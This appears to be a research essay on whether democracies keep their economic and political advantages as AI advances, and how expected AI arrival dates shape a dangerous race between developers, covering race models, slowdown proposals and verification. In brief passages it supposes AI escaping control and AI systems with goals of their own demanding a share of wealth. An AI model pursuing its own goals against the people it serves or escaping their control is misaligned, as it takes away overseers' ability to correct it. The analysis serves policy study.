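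The main difficulty is that countries often become democratic just after a slump. A researcher who ignores this might credit democracy with an ordinary recovery, or blame it for the slump. To deal with this, Acemoglu and colleagues adjusted for each country's recent GDP and permanent characteristics, and compared new democracies with dictatorships whose economies had been on a similar path. They also used events in neighbouring countries to help predict when a country would change, since democracy spreads in regional waves. Their main estimates of democracy's effect on GDP were all between 20 and 25 percent.

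Other economists have disagreed. Robert Barro wrote in 1997 that more political rights have no effect on growth, and a 2005 review concluded that democracy's net effect was negative or null. Acemoglu and colleagues think earlier studies may have conflicted because they mishandled the slump. That is plausible, and it's reassuring that three methods agree. But the third method fails if regional waves of democracy also affect growth in some other way, and that possibility is hard to rule out completely.

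Even if the estimate is right, the gain builds up at about 0.7 percentage points a year for 25 years and then levels off. A country that has been democratic for a century has presumably had most of its gain already. In an earlier version of the study, quoted in Equitable Growth's *Morning Must-Read*, the same economists estimated that 50 years of spreading democracy had raised world GDP by roughly 6 percent, which equals about two years of growth at 3 percent.

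The gain seems to come from more investment, better schooling and health care, economic reforms and less unrest, although the evidence for these channels is weaker. It's also larger where more people have attended secondary school, so part of the advantage may come from making people more productive. That would matter less if AI did most of the work.

Democracies also have a strong record in war. *Tearing at the Seams?* (von Knebel, 2026), a review of research on why democracy spread, notes that they may win partly because they choose their wars carefully. Leaders who could lose office after a defeat have a reason to avoid risky wars. Being selective would help democracies little in a race to build AI, which a rival can start without them. The evidence on innovation is also mixed. One study of 132 countries over 37 years found that autocracies were less innovative, while two others found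 no link between regime type and innovation.

### Democracies are becoming less democratic

The V-Dem Institute at the University of Gothenburg rates the world's governments every year. Its latest assessment, *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026), lists 92 autocracies and 87 democracies at the end of 2025, according to its summary, republished by beSpacific. By V-Dem's measure, the average person now has about as much democracy as in 1978.

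About 74 percent of people live in autocracies and 7 percent in liberal democracies, which combine fair elections with civil liberties and strong checks on the government. The other 19 percent live in countries where elections are still fair but some of those checks have badly weakened, according to UTS's *New study shows global democracy hasn't been this bad since 1978* (2026). These figures depend a lot on India, which V-Dem classes as an autocracy.

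V-Dem no longer classifies the United States as a liberal democracy, for the first time in over 50 years. According to Verfassungsblog's *Losing Liberal Democracy* (2026), V-Dem still considers American elections free and fair but thinks growing presidential power has severely weakened checks and balances. The political scientist Staffan Lindberg called the 2026 midterm elections a critical test in a V-Dem Institute press release. bne IntelliNews' *Democratic decline deepens in Eastern Europe as global slide to autocracy accelerates* reports that 44 countries worldwide are becoming more autocratic, while V-Dem finds only 18 becoming more democratic.

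Freedom House, an American research group, instead gives each country 0 to 4 points on each of 25 indicators, for a maximum of 100, as the University of Padova Human Rights Centre's *The report Freedom in the World 2026* (2026) describes. The United States scored 81 for 2025, level with South Africa, according to L'Orient Today's *US earns its lowest ever score on freedom index* (2026). That is the country's lowest score since the scale began in 2002, but Freedom House still rates it "free". Freedom House reports that the American score has fallen by 12 points in two decades, under presidents of both parties. It also found that freedom declined in 54 countries in 2025 and improved in 35, the twentieth consecutive year of global decline.

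These ratings rely on judgments, such as how much a threat against a journalist matters compared with a biased court. V-Dem and Freedom House disagree about whether the United States still belongs in their top category. Acemoglu and colleagues built their own index partly because errors in the existing ones show changes that never happened. Critics might also question Freedom House's independence because cuts to American foreign aid affected it, although HeraldNet's *It's a free country* notes that the annual report takes no government money. Both organisations agree on the direction of change, which is more convincing than either one's exact numbers.

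Democracies can recover after a bad year, but von Knebel cites a study which found that only about a fifth of democracies avoided breakdown once they had started to become autocratic. In that study, wealth made the process less likely to start but didn't help stop it. Many of the world's democracies are less than a generation old, so the figure may be too pessimistic for the United States.

### Checking the 75 percent

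Althaus and colleagues say that liberal democracies produce roughly 75 percent of world GDP. This can't be right if they use V-Dem's current definition of "liberal democracy", which covers only 7 percent of humanity. World GDP is about $14,000 a person, so that 7 percent would have to produce about $150,000 each, far above even the US average.

The figure of 75 percent of world output is more believable if it covers every country with fair elections. Those countries would have 26 percent of humanity and an average output of about $40,000 per person. But they would include the United States, which produces about a quarter of world output, and without it the share falls to about 50 percent.

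The recent trend also counts somewhat against waiting. In an online comment, Calvin notes that democracies' share of world income rose from 1980 until about 2000 and then began to fall, largely because China grew so quickly. This doesn't contradict Acemoglu and colleagues, who compare a country with what it would have been under another government, and China was poor enough to have a lot of catching up to do. Still, if open societies gain on closed ones over time, we might have expected some sign of it in the past 25 years.

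### If governments stop needing people

Some people think democracy is probably temporary, whatever happens in the next few elections. States have existed for about 5,000 years, and nearly all of them were dictatorships until the last two centuries. Some Greek cities were fairly democratic for a couple of hundred years and then stopped. One person with this view guessed that if people still exist and govern themselves in a thousand years, there is about a 4-in-5 chance that a substantially smaller share of them will live in democracies than today. They later warned against taking the number too seriously.

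Historical examples do little to settle whether open societies will keep their advantages. European witch-hunting rose and disappeared within about two centuries, but Christianity and Islam have lasted far longer. To estimate the odds that they will, we would need a representative sample of two-century trends and a count of how many reversed.

The economic argument is better. When most wealth was land, the rich had reason to fear voters, who could divide up an estate without ruining it. A factory is harder to divide, and its owner can threaten to build the next one abroad. Factory owners also benefited from public schools, because they needed educated workers. Meanwhile, workers had moved into cities, where they could organise, strike and riot, and governments needed them for mass armies. The rich therefore had less to lose by sharing power and more to lose by refusing. If machines did the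 work and the fighting, both changes could reverse.

Von Knebel reaches a similar conclusion from the academic literature. The table shows some of the reasons he gives for democracy's success.

| Why democracy did well | Supporting evidence | What AI might change |
|---|---|---|
| Rulers needed willing soldiers | European countries passed most universal suffrage laws around major wars | Drones and robots could replace soldiers |
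| Employers needed educated workers | Spending on education attracts high-wage employers | AI could do skilled work |
| Owners could move their wealth away from high taxes | Oil states, whose wealth can't move, tend to stay authoritarian | Wealth could depend on a few data centres |
| Democracies handled information better | Soviet planners couldn't process enough of it | AI could process it for a central government |

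Von Knebel thinks the last advantage is the most likely to disappear. He is less sure that the advantage of having educated workers will, because human talent still limits AI development and countries compete for it. But a country can have excellent AI engineers without educating everybody else.

His account is less clear about the role of revolt. He quotes Earl Grey, the British prime minister, who said he wanted electoral reform "to prevent the necessity of revolution". But he concludes that fear of revolt probably wasn't the main reason democracy spread, since countries with heavily armed citizens aren't noticeably more democratic. If he's right, new tools for crushing revolts would harm democracy less than the loss of soldiers' and workers' bargaining power.

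### When repression costs less than sharing

Revolt is central to the model that Acemoglu, Gitmez and Shadmehr (2026), in *Automation and Repression*, use to study the same problem. They divide society into workers, who live on wages, and capitalists, who own the machines. Workers can revolt and seize the machines, but a revolt succeeds only if enough of them join in. If the state does nothing to prevent it, the chance that the regime survives is:

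(1/β) × (workers' share of income / capitalists' share of income)

Here β measures how much workers expect to gain from a successful revolt. If β is 2 and workers receive 60 percent of national income, the regime has a 75 percent chance of survival. If automation cuts the workers' share to 40 percent, that chance falls to 33 percent.

In the model, a state run for capitalists can limit automation, share some of the income with workers or repress them. As automation advances, the state has to share more to prevent a revolt. But the model assumes that repression always costs the same fraction of output, because the state needs a trained security force however many jobs are automated. Repression therefore eventually becomes the better option for the state, unless it is very expensive or the threat of revolt is weak. Adding new kinds of human work to the model doesn't change this result.

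The three economists also consider a country that starts as a democracy, in which workers vote for the highest tax the government can collect. Once the country has enough machines, the capitalists will back a coup if that tax rate is above:

1 − (1 − χ)(1 − R)

If repression costs 20 percent of output and the repressive regime has a 5 percent chance of failing anyway, elites would back a coup when taxes could exceed 24 percent. If AI cut the cost of repression to 5 percent of output, that threshold would fall to about 10 percent.

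Many democracies already tax more than that without provoking a coup, but they are far from full automation. A bigger weakness is the model's assumption that capitalists are a single group that can coordinate a coup. Real owners compete with one another, and many would fear what a dictator might do to them. Historical responses have also varied. Mexico repressed miners who protested about losing their jobs, while the American authorities found new ways to compensate miners after the coal strikes of 1902 and 1943.

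*Automation and Repression* adds that AI surveillance could make repression cheaper, citing research by the economist Martin Beraja and colleagues. In *AI-tocracy* (2023), they combined records of unrest in China with data on AI companies and government contracts for facial recognition. They found that local governments bought more of this AI after unrest, and that the purchases reduced later unrest. The companies that won the contracts then developed more new products for both government and commercial customers, and were more likely to export.

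In the facial recognition industry, repression and innovation seem to have helped each other, which is evidence against the idea that control always leaves dictatorships with worse technology. But facial recognition is an unusually favourable case, because the police want what the companies are good at making. Censors would be much less happy with a chatbot that can discuss history and politics freely, so the result may not apply to more general AI.

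### The case that democracy will last

The most thorough reply is Goldstein and Salib's *Liberalism Forever* (August 2026). They define liberalism as a market economy under democratic government and argue that most of the usual reasons for it will still hold after transformative AI arrives. They compare today's pessimists to Karl Marx, who noticed that industry was putting pressure on wages and concentrating wealth but didn't foresee that democracies would respond with welfare states.

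Goldstein and Salib dispute the idea that AI will make central planning work. A planner with enough computing power could combine existing information, but much of the information an economy depends on is in people's heads, and people reveal it only when they choose between real products at real prices. Goldstein and Salib also argue that even a perfect planner couldn't improve on a well-functioning market without making somebody worse off. A planner might still improve on markets that function badly, but they think AI could help these markets too, by making contracts cheaper to write and pollution easier to measure and tax.

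They then go through five arguments for democracy and concede that one of them, that voters collectively know things a single ruler doesn't, will probably get weaker. This knowledge will matter less if AI makes everyone's predictions very accurate.

They expect the argument about public goods to still apply as AI advances. A dictator with $1 billion to spend could keep 1,000 generals and officials loyal by giving them $1 million each. A president with the same budget who needs 50 million votes could give each voter only $20, so it makes more sense to spend the money on roads or research that everybody can use. AI doesn't obviously change this calculation, as long as the president still needs the votes.

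Democracy also lets the rich make believable promises. If they promise during unrest to share their wealth, the poor can expect them to break that promise once the danger has passed. Giving the poor a vote makes this much harder. Goldstein and Salib admit that the rich would have little reason to promise anything if revolt became impossible. They reply that new weapons might also make ordinary citizens more dangerous, and that AI systems with goals of their own might demand a share of the wealth. Neither possibility is very comforting, and obedient AI systems wouldn't make such demands.

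Goldstein and Salib's strongest argument is probably that democracies can correct errors. Voters can notice that things are going badly and remove whoever is in charge without knowing which policy is best. This ability becomes more valuable if the future is harder to predict and a dictator could live for centuries. They also expect democracy's ability to find compromises to matter more if society includes several kinds of minds with very different values.

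Some writers are sceptical about lock-in because no institution has ever dominated the world in the way that Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman assume. They also see no obvious way for such an institution to arise if AGI emerges in liberal democracies, where elections, rights and the separation of powers exist to prevent it.

Goldstein and Salib add that locked-in values might not be a disaster, since markets can benefit people even when everybody in them is selfish. That may be true of selfish people, but it doesn't help much with fanatics, who might want other people to suffer and wouldn't let them vote or trade freely. Goldstein and Salib accept that lock-in would be more worrying if what matters is something other than satisfying people's preferences.

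Goldstein and Salib also reply to the worry that a state living on taxes from AI companies would neglect its citizens, as some oil states do. Those states own the oil and mostly sell it to foreigners, so they need very little from their own people. A state that taxed privately owned AI would still depend on the owners, who could refuse to pay or threaten to shut down production. Norway has a great deal of oil money, yet it remains very responsive to its voters. Even if a single company owned all the AI, Goldstein and Salib think the majority could vote to take its wealth and share it out.

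### Who enforces an election?

Goldstein and Salib argue that a company that owned everything would be an easy target for voters, while *Automation and Repression* argues that this is when the owners would most want to overthrow the government. Both could be right about what each group would want, so the outcome depends on which group could make the other obey.

Goldstein and Salib mostly assume that elections will still decide who governs. Their opponents ask why anyone powerful enough to ignore an election would respect it. Obedient AI could replace the soldiers and officials who might once have refused to help such a person.

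Norway's example doesn't settle whether open societies will keep their advantages as AI advances, because Norway was already a stable democracy when it discovered oil, and its army still consisted of Norwegians. Similarly, the owners' threat to stop paying taxes works only if the government can't send machines to collect the money.

But pessimists also tend to overlook the courts, habits and written constitutions of existing democracies, which wouldn't vanish even if automation removed the reasons rulers once had for sharing power. A leader would have to dismantle them, and voters could stop him while he still depended on human help. Whether voters succeed may depend more on who controls the first automated armies and police forces than on whether democracy is efficient.

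### What this means for waiting

If open societies' advantages fade, it will be because of what AI can do, whatever the year. Extra years therefore help open societies only if governments and employers still need people during them. On this view, a long delay would be good for open societies if AI barely improved, but could be bad for them if AI did most jobs and ran most armies while falling short of whatever a lock-in requires.

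In the earlier example, democracies are three times as rich as everyone else and grow by 3 percent a year while the others grow by 2 percent. After 20 years, democracies would be about 3.6 times as rich. But if AI reversed the two growth rates after ten years, the ratio would rise to 3.3 and then fall back to 3 by year 20. Waiting the full 20 years would then gain nothing, and the best moment would have been year ten.

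Nobody can see that moment in advance, but some signs would suggest it had arrived or passed. One would be a long fall in workers' share of income, especially if governments also started spending less on schools. Another would be security forces that could put down a large protest with only a few human officers. It would also be a bad sign if there was little unrest in Chinese cities with more surveillance AI even when wages fell, or if censorship stopped slowing research.

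Some other evidence would be less useful. It would matter if new democracies no longer grew faster, but the gain takes 25 years to appear, so we'd learn about it too late. V-Dem and Freedom House publish ratings every year, but a further fall in them wouldn't show that automation was responsible. Media freedom, personal expression and due process have declined most over the past two decades, according to Freedom House's *After 20 Years of Global Decline*, and most of that decline happened before AI could do much.

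It would be much more reassuring if a government with a largely automated army lost an election and left office.

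## How the expected arrival date changes the race

Open societies could keep all their advantages and still cause a catastrophe by building AI carelessly to beat a rival. How careful they are will depend partly on when they expect the race to end. A company that expects transformative AI in thirty years has little to gain from skipping a safety test this month. If it expects to finish in six months, with a rival close behind, skipping the test is more tempting. A forecast that transformative AI will arrive soon can therefore make the race more dangerous even if the forecast is wrong.

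### Trading safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known model of this problem. Several teams compete to build the first AI. Each team has a capability *c* and chooses a safety level *s* from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest value of *c* − *s* wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

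Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival building a working AI at 1 − *e*, where *e* is its enmity towards that rival. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't mind who wins, while one with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's success would be as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams that know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the follower can win only by lowering its own safety below *s* − Δ. Its AI would then work with a probability of almost *s* − Δ. If it lets the leader win instead, it can expect *s*(1 − *e*), because the leader's AI works with probability *s*. The follower has no reason to undercut the leader as long as:

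s(1 − e) ≥ s − Δ

This simplifies to *s* ≤ Δ/*e*. The leader wants to be as safe as it can without losing, so it chooses a safety level of Δ/*e*, capped at 1. The table shows this level for several leads.

| Lead | Enmity 0.4 | Enmity 0.7 | Enmity 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.14 | 0.10 |
| 0.2 | 0.50 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| 0.4 | 1.00 | 0.57 | 0.40 |

When one team leads by 0.2, raising enmity from 0.4 to 1 increases the chance of a disaster from 50 to 80 percent. The same team wins the race in both cases.

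Fear of an extremist rival can do harm even when it is justified. Suppose the leader is an extremist group, and the follower is right that its success would be as bad as a disaster. The follower's willingness to cut corners makes the extremists drop precautions to stay ahead, and they still finish first. This replaces some of the chance of extremist rule with a chance of disaster, which is no better by the follower's own values and worse for anyone who thinks extremist rule might be survivable. The loss is greater if the two teams are moderates who have misjudged each other, because either team's success would have been fine.

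*Racing to the Precipice* gives every team the same enmity, but in this two-team case only the follower's enmity affects the result, because the leader would rather win than lose however it feels about the follower. So an open society that is ahead of a fanatical state can't make the race safer just by being less afraid. It would need to widen its lead or make its victory less frightening to the other side, as Aschenbrenner hoped to do by promising to leave adversaries alone. That promise might reassure a pragmatic government, but probably not someone who considers all outsiders evil.

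Armstrong and colleagues leave out enmities above 1, where a team would rather have a disaster than see its rival succeed. This omission seems important for fanatics. By the same reasoning, a leader with a lead of 0.2 would still keep its safety at 0.2 at these enmities, because a follower with no precautions left to drop couldn't overtake it. But a real fanatic who preferred a disaster might cause one on purpose, and the model doesn't include that option.

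It also leaves out theft, sabotage and agreements between teams. Each team chooses its safety level once, and the race has a single winner.

### How the date enters the model

The model doesn't include the arrival date, but the date could affect all its inputs. The leader's safety depends on the ratio of its lead to the follower's enmity. Suppose that if transformative AI arrives soon, the lead is 0.2 and enmity is 1, so safety is 0.2. Ten years later the lead might be only 0.1, but if better relations had reduced enmity to 0.4, safety would be slightly higher, at 0.25. A delay makes the leader more careful only if enmity falls by a bigger proportion than the lead does. If relations worsened and the lead shrank over those ten years, both changes would reduce safety.

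The date could also change how many teams compete and what they know about one another. The next table shows the chance of a disaster when each team's capability is a random number between 0 and 1, based on the formulas in *Racing to the Precipice*.

| Teams | Enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows them all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.4 | 0% | 52% | 35% |
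| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.4 | 50% | 68% | 60% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

Adding teams makes the race more dangerous in every column here, but Armstrong and colleagues found an exception. If teams know only their own capabilities, and capability matters much more than risk-taking, adding teams can reduce the danger because a weak and reckless team is less likely to win. A later arrival date might mean more competitors as AI gets cheaper, or fewer if the cost of staying at the frontier keeps rising.

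The surprising result is that the race is safest when nobody knows who is ahead, because dropping a precaution might then gain a team nothing. In 2013, the three researchers thought real teams were effectively in this position, because nobody knew how hard AI was or which methods would work. Companies now compare their models' test scores every few weeks, so they have already lost some of the protection that ignorance gave them. They'll probably know even more about their positions as transformative AI gets closer.

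More knowledge can also make the race safer. At an enmity of 0.4, the race is safer when every team knows every team's capability than when each knows only its own. A leader who can see that it's far ahead can be careful and still expect to win.

In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) studied this trade-off for states racing to deploy a dangerous military technology. States that learn about each other's capabilities may compete less if they find they are far apart, or harder if they find they are close. Emery-Xu and colleagues also conclude that a race is usually more dangerous when a small lead gives a large chance of victory. A fast takeoff would make a small lead matter that much, so it could make teams less careful as well as giving them less time.

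*Safety Not Guaranteed* uses another model to suggest that the follower's position matters too. In that model, a weak or only moderately hostile follower doesn't use a risky technology unless it catches up. The danger comes from a very hostile follower that is close behind and willing to take the risk. The most fanatical states of 2026 are hostile enough to fit this description, but they are far from the frontier.

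### Races that end soon and races that end late

Unlike Armstrong and colleagues, Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019) model time directly in *To regulate or not*. In their model, teams go through rounds of development until one reaches "AI supremacy" in some field. A round is worth 4 units to whoever finishes it first, precautions cost 1 unit a round, and the final prize is worth 10,000 units. If the race lasts 100 rounds, the prize is worth 100 units a round and hardly anything else matters. If it lasts a million rounds, the prize is worth only 0.01 units a round, and teams care much more about the products they can sell along the way.

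A careless team works 1.5 times as fast as a careful one but might suffer a setback that costs it everything. Take a short race in which the chance of a setback is 60 percent, and count half the prize at normal speed as 1. Two careful teams get 1 each. A careless team racing a careful one takes the whole prize 1.5 times as fast, but only 40 percent of the time, so it gets:

0.4 × 1.5 × 2 = 1.2

The careful team gets nothing. If both teams are careless, each gets 0.4 × 1.5, or 0.6. Both would be better off if both were careful, but each can gain by cutting corners while the other doesn't.

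Careful development is generally better for the teams as a group if the chance of a setback is more than 1 − 1/*s*, where *s* is the speed of a careless team. But teams in the model copy whichever strategy is doing well, and careful strategies have the advantage only if that chance is more than 1 − 1/(3*s*). If *s* is 1.5, the thresholds are 33 and 78 percent. When the chance is between these thresholds, teams tend to become careless even though this leaves them all worse off, and Han and colleagues think regulation is necessary. The range between the thresholds grows if more teams join the race.

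In a long race, caution usually spreads among teams without much help. When the risks are small, teams can even be more cautious than is best for them. Han and colleagues conclude that regulators need to know whether the race will end early or late, but not exactly when.

This partly supports people who want transformative AI to arrive later. In the model, the number of rounds is fixed and teams don't change strategy just because the end is near. But a real thirty-year race eventually has only one year left. If teams then act as they would in a one-year race, a late arrival would postpone the most dangerous period without removing it, unless people had used the earlier years to build trust or make rules.

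Beliefs about when AGI will arrive could also bring the dangerous period forward. Han and colleagues note that talk about how close AGI is might strongly influence the race. Companies convinced that it will arrive in 2028 might cut corners now, even if it takes until 2050. This is a good reason to be careful with confident short forecasts, but not a reason to hide one that is probably right.

The model has other gaps. A careful team gets none of the prize even if its careless rival has a setback and drops out. Nobody in the model cares who wins, so a win by an open society counts the same as a win by a fanatical one. The rounds don't correspond to any particular number of months, so we can't use the model to say whether 2032 would be an early arrival.

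### The case for slowing together

A company that slows down alone might let a rival get ahead, so most people who want a slowdown want a joint one. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) reports that Amodei agreed this would be better for the world, but thought an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach.

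People who expect everyone to race often describe the situation as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, think it's closer to a trust dilemma, in which each side would rather hold back if it were confident that the other would too. The case for an American race to superintelligence often assumes that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage and that states want above all to survive. Katzke and Futerman argue that these assumptions make the race extremely dangerous, because it would raise the risks of war between great powers, of losing control of the AI and of undermining liberal democracy.

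Some invented numbers show the difference. Suppose that slowing down together is worth 10 to each side, racing alone is worth 8, racing together is worth 3, and slowing down alone is worth 0. If *p* is the chance that the rival slows down, a side should slow down when:

10p > 8p + 3(1 − p)

This holds if *p* is more than 60 percent. But if racing alone is worth 12, racing is better at any level of trust. A nearer arrival date could raise the value of racing alone from 8 towards 12, since a rival would have less time to recover from falling behind. It could also lower the value if people thought that AI built in a hurry would escape control. People often disagree about racing because they disagree about this value.

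Trust can also change. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that racing makes opponents more likely to race, which reduces the benefit of starting a race. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) argues that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence.

In a later paper, *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) ask whether two profit-seeking companies could slow down without a government making them. In their model, the risk of disaster starts when the more advanced company's AI gets ahead of safety research, and it grows as the gap widens. Suppose that racing together would increase both companies' profits by 20 percent a year, and that safety research moves at half the speed of an all-out race. Keeping pace with safety research then lowers each company's annual profit growth by about 10 percentage points, so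 both are better off slowing down if racing would carry the equivalent of more than a 10 percent risk of disaster a year.

Even then, each company might race because it expects the other to. Fudenberg and Koh find that companies will race if the risk is low. At intermediate levels, racing and slowing down can both be stable, so the outcome depends on what each company expects the other to do. Racing stops being stable only when the risk is high. In their model, companies earn profits indefinitely and none ever wins outright. It therefore leaves out the main worry about lock-in, which is that a company or country that slows down might never get another chance.

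The idea had considerable support by the autumn of 2026. More than 1,300 computer scientists signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter that asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing AI down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei proposed that companies admit independent evaluators and give them access similar to an employee's, that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and that democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, agreed and promised to admit evaluators too.

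Amodei thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because researchers could learn little about the dangers from such weak AI. He now believes that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, provided researchers spent it on making AI safe. By this argument, the best time to slow down is shortly before AI reaches those levels, when the temptation to race is also greatest.

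### Does a pause spend the lead?

Suppose the United States is nine months ahead of China and slows to half speed while China keeps its pace. China catches up after 18 months. The United States makes nine months of progress in that time, so it gains nine extra months for safety work. If it stopped completely, it would gain the same nine months, but China would catch up after nine months instead of 18. A country can't gain more time than its lead without falling behind, unless its rival also slows down.

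Amodei's extra year or two is longer than most estimates of the American lead. He wants to make up the difference with export controls, better protection against theft and measures against distillation, according to The Indian Express's *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. China might also slow down a little, since its companies would have less to copy.

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, argues that this isn't enough. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead, so a deal with China is probably necessary. He wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible to show that it's serious, and then try very hard to negotiate. If China seemed determined to race whatever happened, the United States would resume research, going as slowly as it could without losing.

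The opposing view is that any pause gives an advantage to whoever doesn't join it or only pretends to. President Trump rejected Amodei's proposal on the grounds that "whoever wins AI wins", as Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Beijing also objected, calling the proposal a "Cold War playbook". The *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, said it was an attempt to hold back China's AI and protect an American monopoly.

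The Chinese complaint has some basis. Amodei wants China to cooperate on safety while the United States keeps restricting China's access to chips, and a follower is unlikely to accept a deal that makes its position worse. *The IAEA Solution* describes a more attractive offer, in which the follower gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. This can give both sides a reason to keep the agreement. But when the rewards for being first are high, it works only if the gap between leader and follower is neither too large nor too small.

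A joint slowdown would also have to include the least cautious developer capable of reaching the frontier. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites a 2020 study that found 72 AGI research programmes in 37 countries, several led by people who dismissed safety concerns. Most of these programmes couldn't have competed at the frontier of 2026, so a deal wouldn't need to include them all. The most important participants would be the companies and states that already have very large numbers of chips.

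Other critics distrust the people proposing the slowdown or the officials who would have power over AI. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic is winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public, and objects to letting the industry regulate itself. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, objects that Amodei spends pages on making AI behave and none on restraining the officials who could switch it off. Restraining officials matters for lock-in because the power to decide which companies could train AI would be very useful to a leader who planned to seize control.

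### What happened in 2026

OpenAI paused training of GPT-6 Astra for a little over two weeks, then released the model to a limited set of users, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race*. It later dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra.

Anthropic delayed for longer. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November 2026, Amodei said the company had postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* quotes him as saying that no security incident caused the delay. Anthropic also stopped using new frontier models to research their successors during the first 14 days after training, except for safety work. It is moving more than 100 people to safety and security, and says it has fixed over 18,000 internal security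 problems. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, Amodei calls these measures experiments and doesn't promise to make them permanent.

Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks would be almost half of a three-month lead.

Google didn't visibly slow down. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), which is openly hostile to Amodei's proposals, Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, and Google says the last of them ranks first on an index of coding agents. Google must have started developing those models well before Anthropic announced its delay, so we can't tell from the releases whether it sped up in response. But they suggest that Hassabis's support for slowing together hasn't yet stopped Google from releasing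 new models while Anthropic holds back.

The delays show that a leading company can slow down for weeks without a law or a treaty, but they aren't a good test of whether companies would slow down for a year. Zvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Anthropic is still racing to superintelligence while trying to set a good example, and that this encourages others to race too.

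Amodei now thinks voluntary action isn't enough, because a single company that refused could endanger everyone. He wants Congress to require a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before companies can use a much more capable model to help build the next one. Under his proposal, regulators could also block the training or use of a model whose safeguards weren't adequate for its abilities, although he doesn't propose specific thresholds. He still rejects a full stop, partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill that would ban superintelligence, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*.

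The United States and China have made less progress towards a slowdown. In September they agreed to hold talks on the risks and benefits of advanced AI, and to create a channel for telling each other about incidents (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). They couldn't agree on a name for the talks, which the White House calls a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and the Chinese government calls an "AI Dialogue" (ChinaTechNews, 2026, *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*).

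Before Trump met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen in November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the talks would aim to prevent misunderstandings, share good ways of testing advanced models and keep human judgment in control (Mint, *Trump's Treasury Secretary*). Afterwards he said the two leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions that use AI. No written statement from the meeting included this agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. On the same trip, Trump said he opposed any "globalist regulation" that would stifle the technology.

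By early December 2026, the two governments had a way to talk about accidents but had not announced an agreement to slow down. Anthropic's training delay was due to end in January, though Amodei said he would extend it if the safety work wasn't going well enough. His plans for legislation were still only proposals.

### What inspectors would have to see

Rivals can see when a company releases a model, but they can't easily see what it has built and kept for itself. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, hidden progress makes a slowdown harder to maintain, because a cheater can build a bigger lead before anyone responds. *Racing to the Precipice* seems to find the opposite, that knowing about rivals' progress makes things worse, but its teams choose their safety level once and can't react to each other. Companies that can react need to know whether their rivals are keeping a promise to slow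 down.

Violations of an agreement to slow AI development need to be detected faster when transformative AI is close. Suppose every country agrees to go at half speed, but one secretly continues at full speed. If the others take six months to find out, it gains three months of progress on them. They could recover from that if transformative AI were ten years away, but the lead might be decisive if it were almost finished. An early agreement could therefore use slower and less intrusive inspections, although governments will probably feel less need for an agreement at that stage.

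*Racing to Ruin* finds that if companies learn too slowly that a rival has stopped, both may race until a disaster happens. Learning sooner isn't always enough, because each company might wait for the other to stop first. If the companies trust each other too little, the race in the model always ends in disaster.

Within a single country, evaluators embedded in AI companies could do much of the checking. They could see when a company starts training a new model, what the model can do before its release, and whether staff are using it to build the next one. Bank supervisors already work inside banks similarly. A government could force companies to admit the evaluators and punish anyone who lied.

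Compliance with an agreement is much harder to verify between countries. Inspectors would have to know where the large collections of chips are and whether anyone is using them for a forbidden training run. They would also need to detect better algorithms, which can make AI more capable without new chips. And a Chinese inspector with an employee's access to OpenAI could learn what Chinese companies want to know, so neither the US nor China is likely to let the other's inspectors look closely.

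A slowdown would also give thieves more time to steal unreleased models, so every member would have to protect its models' weights. Anthropic says it is delaying partly to do this.
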